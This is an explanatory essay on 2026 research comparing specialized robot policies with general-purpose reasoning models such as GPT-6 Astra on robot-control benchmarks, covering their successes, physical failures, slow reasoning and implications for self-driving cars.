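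The flood in San Antonio is much weaker evidence. The Waymo car detected that the water might be impassable and could have stopped, but outsiders don't know its estimate of the depth. According to Waymo's filing, the defect affected cars on faster roads, which may mean that they stopped for similar water on slower ones. If so, those stops would serve as a matched control and suggest that the software knew enough about water but misjudged the danger of stopping. The public record doesn't include such cases, though, or a series of similar floods that would show whether the error recurs. People who understand floods also drive into them, so $P(E \mid K)$ isn't especially small.

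The removed bottle seems like the clearest of the three examples, but it doesn't clearly meet the second condition. The cameras showed that the salad dressing was gone, and the arm could have stayed still. But its policy produces a batch of movements whatever the cameras show, and it has no way to report that something is missing, much like the network that had to call a meaningless pattern a crossword puzzle. Zhou and colleagues also gave no counts for this demonstration.

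Zhang and colleagues' tests with swapped objects are fairer, because the requested object was still on the table and the arm only had to reach for a different spot. The models usually succeeded when nothing had moved, and the error recurred across five tasks. These results meet all four conditions about as well as any published results on robot arms.

The mistake shows specifically that these policies, after training on scenes that hardly varied, couldn't reliably use an object's name to find it. With different training, π0.5 followed a moved object when controlling a real arm. Even in simulation, it had registered more about an object's new position than its performance showed.

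## Whether general-purpose reasoning models remove the failures

General-purpose reasoning models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude, have learned a great deal about bottles, floods and traffic police, mostly from text and images. In 2026, researchers began letting these models operate robots directly. If specialized policies fail because they lack broad knowledge, a reasoning model should handle a changed task better, even with little or no practice on the robot. The best models handle such changes much better, but they are slow and fail at many tasks that specialized policies do well.

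### How a reasoning model operates a robot

A robot-use agent is a reasoning model that uses a robot as a tool, much as it might use a calculator or a web browser. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) writes that researchers commonly expected reasoning models to help with planning but not to control a robot's movements, because they considered the models too slow, poor at judging space, and weak on causes and physics.

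Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested three models on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. In each turn, the model receives images from cameras on the robot's head and both wrists, along with each hand's current position. It reasons about the task and chooses where one or both hands should go next, at what angle, and how far to open the gripper. Then it gets new images and chooses again, up to 100 times.

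Ordinary software then checks whether the arm can reach the chosen pose, calculates the joint angles and moves the arm. If the pose is out of reach, the software returns an error and the robot stays still. After each move, the software reports how far the hand ended up from its target. It includes no learned policy and no ready-made command for picking things up. It also doesn't provide the objects' locations, so the model has to estimate them from the images.

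The model can also give up and explain why, which the arms that reached for a missing bottle could not do.

### Results from July to October 2026

Anthropic's tests in July found little ability of this kind. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave several companies' models direct control of a simulated arm in kitchen tasks adapted from LIBERO. The simulator paused while a model was reasoning, so models weren't penalized for being slow. The models completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview did best. Newer models were better at reaching and grasping the right object, but they still rarely finished a task.

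The researchers also let models supervise a VLA and overrule the movements it proposed. The pair did worse than the VLA alone, and older models ruined most of its work. The strongest models helped only on tasks the VLA could not do by itself.

By September, a general-purpose model had outperformed all 40 specialized policies on the public RoboDojo leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra through 2,100 RoboDojo trials, and it succeeded in 22.5%. The best specialized policy, DM0.5, scored 19.3%, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 scored 6.9%. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.9% with the same software and instructions as GPT-6 Astra.

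Astra seems to be much better than GPT-5.5 at turning broad knowledge into positions in space. Broad knowledge alone can't explain Astra's lead, because GPT-5.5 was also trained on text about bottles and towers of blocks. It's unclear where Astra's ability came from, and Zhang and colleagues can't rule out that its training data included material related to the benchmark.

In October, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reported that Astra also led on RoboLab, with 57.1% against 28.0% for π0.5. RoboLab has no demonstrations for developers to train on, so it is a fairly clean test of performance on unfamiliar tasks.

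The same team ran Astra on LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark where the arms had kept returning to familiar places. Astra succeeded in 98.3% of 800 trials with new instructions or swapped objects, including all 20 based on the salad dressing task. π0.5 had scored between 1% and 38%, depending on the kind of task and change. However, Astra already had notes from exploring these same kinds of change.

Robots with legs are harder to control. None of the models in Anthropic's July tests could get a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. In the October report, Astra directed a real humanoid, the Unitree G1, whose built-in software handled the walking. Astra succeeded in two of three attempts to pick up an object and drop it, and in all three attempts to turn, approach a target and stop.

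### A new task in a familiar scene

*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, also from November, makes the most revealing comparison with a specialized policy. Researchers from MIT and elsewhere took an open reasoning model with 27 billion weights and trained it on LIBERO by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. The model tried each task several times from the same starting scene. Attempt $i$ earned a reward $R_i$ of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and the researchers converted the rewards into a score called the advantage:

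$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes the reasoning and movements in attempts with a positive advantage more probable, and those in the other attempts less probable. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from them, so this method requires a model that already succeeds sometimes.

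This model succeeded in only 1.6% of LIBERO trials at first, but after training it reached 74.4%. The researchers then compared it with published results for π0.5, which had learned the same tasks from demonstrations. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Test | Trained reasoning model | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks | 74.4 | 96.9 |
| New task in a familiar scene | 57.4 | 0.75 |
| Objects in swapped positions | 57.5 | 20.8 |

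π0.5 was better at the original tasks, and it kept its lead when only the wording of the instruction or the look of the objects changed. It lost the lead when the arm had to do something different.

The reward alone doesn't explain this result. In most LIBERO scenes, a model that always reached for the dressing's usual place would earn as much reward as one that read the instruction. But the reasoning model could read instructions and recognize objects before it trained on LIBERO, and the researchers think reinforcement learning taught it to act on what it read. π0.5 also started from a model that connects words with pictures, but imitation training apparently didn't require it to keep using that connection.

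The two systems differ in size and training method, and only one of them reasons at length before it moves, so the comparison can't show which of these differences is responsible. Reasoning does matter to the new model, whose success on the original tasks fell from 74.4% to 21.9% when a setting cut its reasoning to about a quarter of the usual length. Some of that drop may have come from the unfamiliar setting, since the model had trained only with long reasoning.

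After further training on two RoboDojo tasks in simulation, the model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot that it had never used. Without that training, it failed all 30. The trials used the same two kinds of task as the training, picking up an object and lining up blocks, so they mainly tested transfer to a new robot rather than to a new task.

### Solving equations and knocking over towers

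Astra's lead on RoboDojo comes from a very uneven set of results. Zhang and colleagues list tasks on which either Astra or the specialized policies almost always fail while the other side does fairly well. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialized policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60 | 0.7 |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60 | 4.7 |
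| Solve an equation with blocks | 40 | 0 |
| Stack blocks as instructed | 40 | 2.7 |
| Build a tower | 2 | 78.7 |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0 | 59.3 |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 0 | 58.7 |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4 | 42.0 |

Astra surely knows the rules of tic-tac-toe, so it probably failed at handling the pieces. In one attempt at the tower, its arm knocked over the finished part while reaching for the next block. In a task based on mahjong, it picked out the correct matching tile in at least one trial but never completed the task. The best policy succeeded in 90% of trials. These results are close to the reverse of Dennett's "competence without comprehension", because Astra often understands what the task requires but can't carry it out.

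Astra fails partly because it judges distances only roughly. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) had it estimate how far objects were from the camera. Its average error in three examples was about 2 to 4 centimeters, which is accurate enough to grasp a bottle but not to fit a tube into a rack. When they gave it exact distances for every point in the image, its success rate on four difficult tasks rose from 47.5% to 67.5%.

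Besides having difficulty with distance, Astra struggled to move and turn the arm in a precise, coordinated way. The same researchers designed tasks that are easy to understand but require such movement, and Astra succeeded in just 11.1% of them. The interface may be part of the cause, because a model that chooses one pose at a time and then waits for new images can't easily pour smoothly or catch something on a moving conveyor.

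But Astra does some physical tasks well. Its partial-credit score for folding clothes on RoboDojo was 76, while the best of the four leading policies scored 58. It also coped with some strange disturbances. When Zhang and colleagues turned all the camera images upside down in eight scenes where it could already pick up the right object, it still succeeded in all eight.

When researchers reversed the direction of every axis in the model's commands, it succeeded in four of eight trials. In one success, it first moved the hand the wrong way, then noted that its "forward/back estimate was reversed" and corrected itself. The altered limits in its instructions may have helped it detect the reversal, and eight trials are very few. But a policy that can only return to a familiar place could not make such a correction.

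### Hints, demonstrations and extra time

The comparison with specialized policies was unequal. On RoboDojo, the reasoning models received a description of each task and of the stages that earned partial credit, and nobody reran the policies with the same text. But the policies could train on demonstrations for four of the benchmark's five task groups, while Astra was given none in the main test.

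Many of the tasks that only Astra could do are in the fifth group, which has no demonstrations, so missing training data may explain much of the policies' failure there. It doesn't explain why they also failed to push the T-shaped block or arrange the digits, because those tasks belong to a group with demonstrations.

Astra's own scores depend heavily on the conditions. The following table shows success rates in percent. The first two rows come from Zhang and colleagues, the third from Zhou and colleagues, the next three from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, and the last from the MIT-led team.

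| What Astra received | Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration, in pictures and hand positions | RoboDojo | 22.9 | 17.9 |
| One demonstration, in words | RoboDojo | 22.9 | 12.9 |
| A demonstration in pictures, words and movements | LIBERO-Plus | 64.0 | 86.0 |
| Notes and code prepared from many demonstrations | RoboDojo | 15.6 | 29.7 |
| Ten times as many steps, with prepared notes | RoboDojo | 27.6 | 81.9 |
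| Ten times as many steps | RoboLab | 57.1 | 69.2 |
| Maximum instead of medium reasoning effort | LIBERO | 49.3 | 80.6 |

The studies disagree about whether demonstrations help, probably because they used different kinds. A single example from a differently arranged table may have led Astra to copy positions that no longer fit. The demonstrations that helped were more detailed or closer to the test. In the October report, the benefit shrank as the test tasks became less similar to the demonstrated ones. The report's near-perfect scores on some benchmarks therefore depend partly on familiar data, as the specialized policies' scores do.

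Extra steps helped because Astra often noticed a failed attempt and tried something else, which is a real ability that a person would also use. But the policies' published scores come from runs with the standard number of steps, so comparing them with the 81.9% would be unfair.

Retrying is also much riskier on a real robot. Zhang and colleagues stopped their real-robot trials because Astra repeatedly chose unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Only one of the 33 trials they kept was a full success. Astra did better on simple tasks in the October report, succeeding in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects, but it failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug.

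### When the world doesn't wait

Most of these simulators pause the simulation while the model reasons. RoboDojo's standard limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, depending on the task. In the October tests, Astra took an average of 55 minutes of computing to choose those movements. Even on a benchmark it nearly solved, each trial took almost an hour and cost about a dollar.

The October report also introduces a simulated apartment in which time keeps running. In one test, Astra was frying an egg and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner wasn't off until about 90 seconds later, and by then the egg had charred. In another, it put milk in the refrigerator, then carried fruit to the table and left the refrigerator door open for almost eight minutes. It also let a sink overflow because it kept pushing a tap handle that it needed to turn.

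These few selected episodes don't measure how often Astra succeeds, but they resemble weaknesses that the team found on the standard benchmarks. Astra often misjudges whether a physical task is complete. It treated a mug as hung because the handle overlapped a peg in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table. It sometimes undoes its own progress. After hanging up a pair of headphones, it adjusted them and pulled them off their stand. It also can't recover from some mistakes, such as spilling liquid, however many steps remain.

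People seldom leave a tap running in an overflowing sink. Astra almost certainly knows that running taps fill sinks and that hot pans keep cooking. It had trouble using that knowledge at the right moment, when it was busy with something else or still working out what to do.

### Reasoning models in cars

A car has even less time, because its controls have to respond within milliseconds. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, think reasoning is replacing perception as the main obstacle to better self-driving cars. In their example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the street slows down because a child may be running after it, even though no child is in view. Language models easily make this kind of inference in writing, though Mitchell and Marcus say machines can't make it. But Yu and colleagues see an unresolved conflict between slow reasoning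 and the response speed a car needs.

The MIT-led team's model gives an idea of the gap. It produces about 3,230 tokens, or pieces of words, before each movement. At 747 tokens per second on a single top-end processor, that takes about 4.3 seconds. A car at 40 mph, the speed limit on the flooded road in San Antonio, covers 59 feet per second, so it would travel

$$59 \times 4.3 \approx 250 \text{ feet}$$

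before the model had finished its first thought about the water.

Developers have found ways around this. Waymo uses its vision-language model only to help with rare scenes and leaves the rest to faster software, and developers use NVIDIA's Alpamayo models to train smaller networks. But a small network trained to copy a large model's decisions is still learning by imitation, so it could learn shortcuts to the large model's answers, just as other policies learn shortcuts to a human driver's actions.

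Slow reasoning is more useful once a car has stopped. The Waymo car in Austin had stopped when it sent a remote worker a question about the school bus. A good vision-language model could probably answer that question within seconds, and might have done better than the worker. Waymo hasn't published how often its own model helps in such cases.

It is also unclear whether a driving model's stated reasons affect what it does. Song and colleagues' driving models planned about equally well without their written reasoning, while the MIT-led team's robot model did far worse with less reasoning. Training may explain the difference. The driving models learned mostly from explanations written to fit a path that was already known, whereas the robot model's reasoning was rewarded only when the movements that followed it succeeded. But a short round of reinforcement learning hadn't changed the driving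 models.

Even reasoning that guides an action can be wrong about the world, as Astra's was about the mug. A car might likewise conclude that a closed lane is open and drive in among road workers, and its stated reason would still match its action. Researchers could test whether the reasoning guides the action by changing "the lane is closed" to "the lane is open" partway through the model's reasoning, keeping the images the same, and checking whether the planned path changes.

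### What each view gains and loses

Critics such as Mitchell and Marcus were right that specialized machines lacked something general. Models with broad knowledge handle new requests in familiar scenes far better than π0.5, although GPT-5.5's low score shows that such knowledge isn't enough. The critics' doubts about training look weaker, because reasoning models also learn from statistical patterns in enormous amounts of data, and nobody had to write common sense down for them. Mitchell can still point to the open refrigerator and the overflowing sink as evidence that these models don't reliably use what they know.

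The results count against the idea that a machine has to learn through a body before it can make sense of a task. Astra beat policies trained on large amounts of robot data, mainly on tasks where the hard part was understanding the request. The results fit much better with the view that learning through a body matters for practiced skill, because Astra is worst at inserting, pouring and other tasks that depend on fine control.

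Brooks's emphasis on touch also gets some support. Zhou and colleagues tested Astra on five tasks that involve contact, and it succeeded in 14% of trials with camera images alone. Adding the forces on the gripper as written numbers raised success to 50%, while adding readings from the same sensors as images raised it to only 30%. The model needed information about contact, but it could use that information as text, without anything like a human hand or a lifetime of handling objects.

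Enactivists could point out that Astra had nothing to lose when it damaged equipment. In one of the October trials, however, it set its own temperature limit for a robot hand, and the attempt stopped when the hand reached 62 °C. This crude form of self-protection came from general knowledge about motors, not from a need to survive.

There is evidence both for and against the view that the machines lack a world model. Astra did better on RoboLab than the specialized policies that predict future images, which is some evidence against LeCun's claim that language models have too little physical understanding. But several of Astra's failures came from not predicting what its own movement would do. It reached for a block through the tower it had built. When it let go of a refrigerator door to get some bacon, the door swung shut. A planner that tried out each movement in an accurate simulation might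 have avoided both mistakes.

The speed of progress is the strongest support for the engineering view. Within a few months, the best published scores for direct control on LIBERO tasks rose from 5.5% to about 80%, though the tests used different interfaces. Combining systems also works better than it did in July. In the October report, π0.5 alone succeeded in 6.9% of RoboDojo trials and Astra alone in 15.6%. When Astra reviewed and corrected the movements that π0.5 proposed, the success rate was 25.8%. Adding prepared notes raised it to 54.2%.

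Specialized policies can improve on unfamiliar tasks too. In *VICTR*, Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a version of π0.5 a few demonstrations to use while it worked on real tasks that it hadn't trained on. Its success rate rose from a few percent to about a quarter. But the largest gains on new requests came from models with general knowledge rather than from adding more examples of each failure, so engineers who expected to solve the problem by collecting more robot data were at best partly right.

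### An experiment that could decide between them

The October report proposes tests in which the robot's controller gets no demonstrations and the clock keeps running. Researchers could use these tests to compare the four views by having several controllers operate the same robot. One would be a specialized policy trained on widely varied scenes in which objects often change places. Another would be a reasoning model, and a third would be the same model with a world model that checks each movement before the arm makes it. The last would be a human operator who, like the reasoning model, sees only the robot's camera images and can only choose the robot hand's next pose.

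The operator's results matter most because they would show how much of the failure comes from the interface. If she also knocks over the tower, researchers can learn little from this task about what Astra lacks. If she builds it easily, the model is missing something that she has. Researchers could then give both of them force readings. If the difference comes from practiced skill and touch, the readings should narrow the gap between Astra and the operator on tasks that involve contact, and further practice should narrow it more.

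The other controllers would test the other views. If the failures come from unfinished engineering, the specialized policy should handle new kinds of change once its training data vary enough. Mitchell and Marcus would expect it to fail on any kind of change missing from that data. If the main problem is prediction, the added world model should prevent most of the failures involving collisions and swinging doors. Enactivists would expect all the machines to keep neglecting running taps and hot burners, because nothing in the apartment matters to the machines.

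The researchers would have to choose the changes in advance and keep them out of every machine's training. They could begin by removing the bottle and giving each controller a way to report that the bottle is missing.
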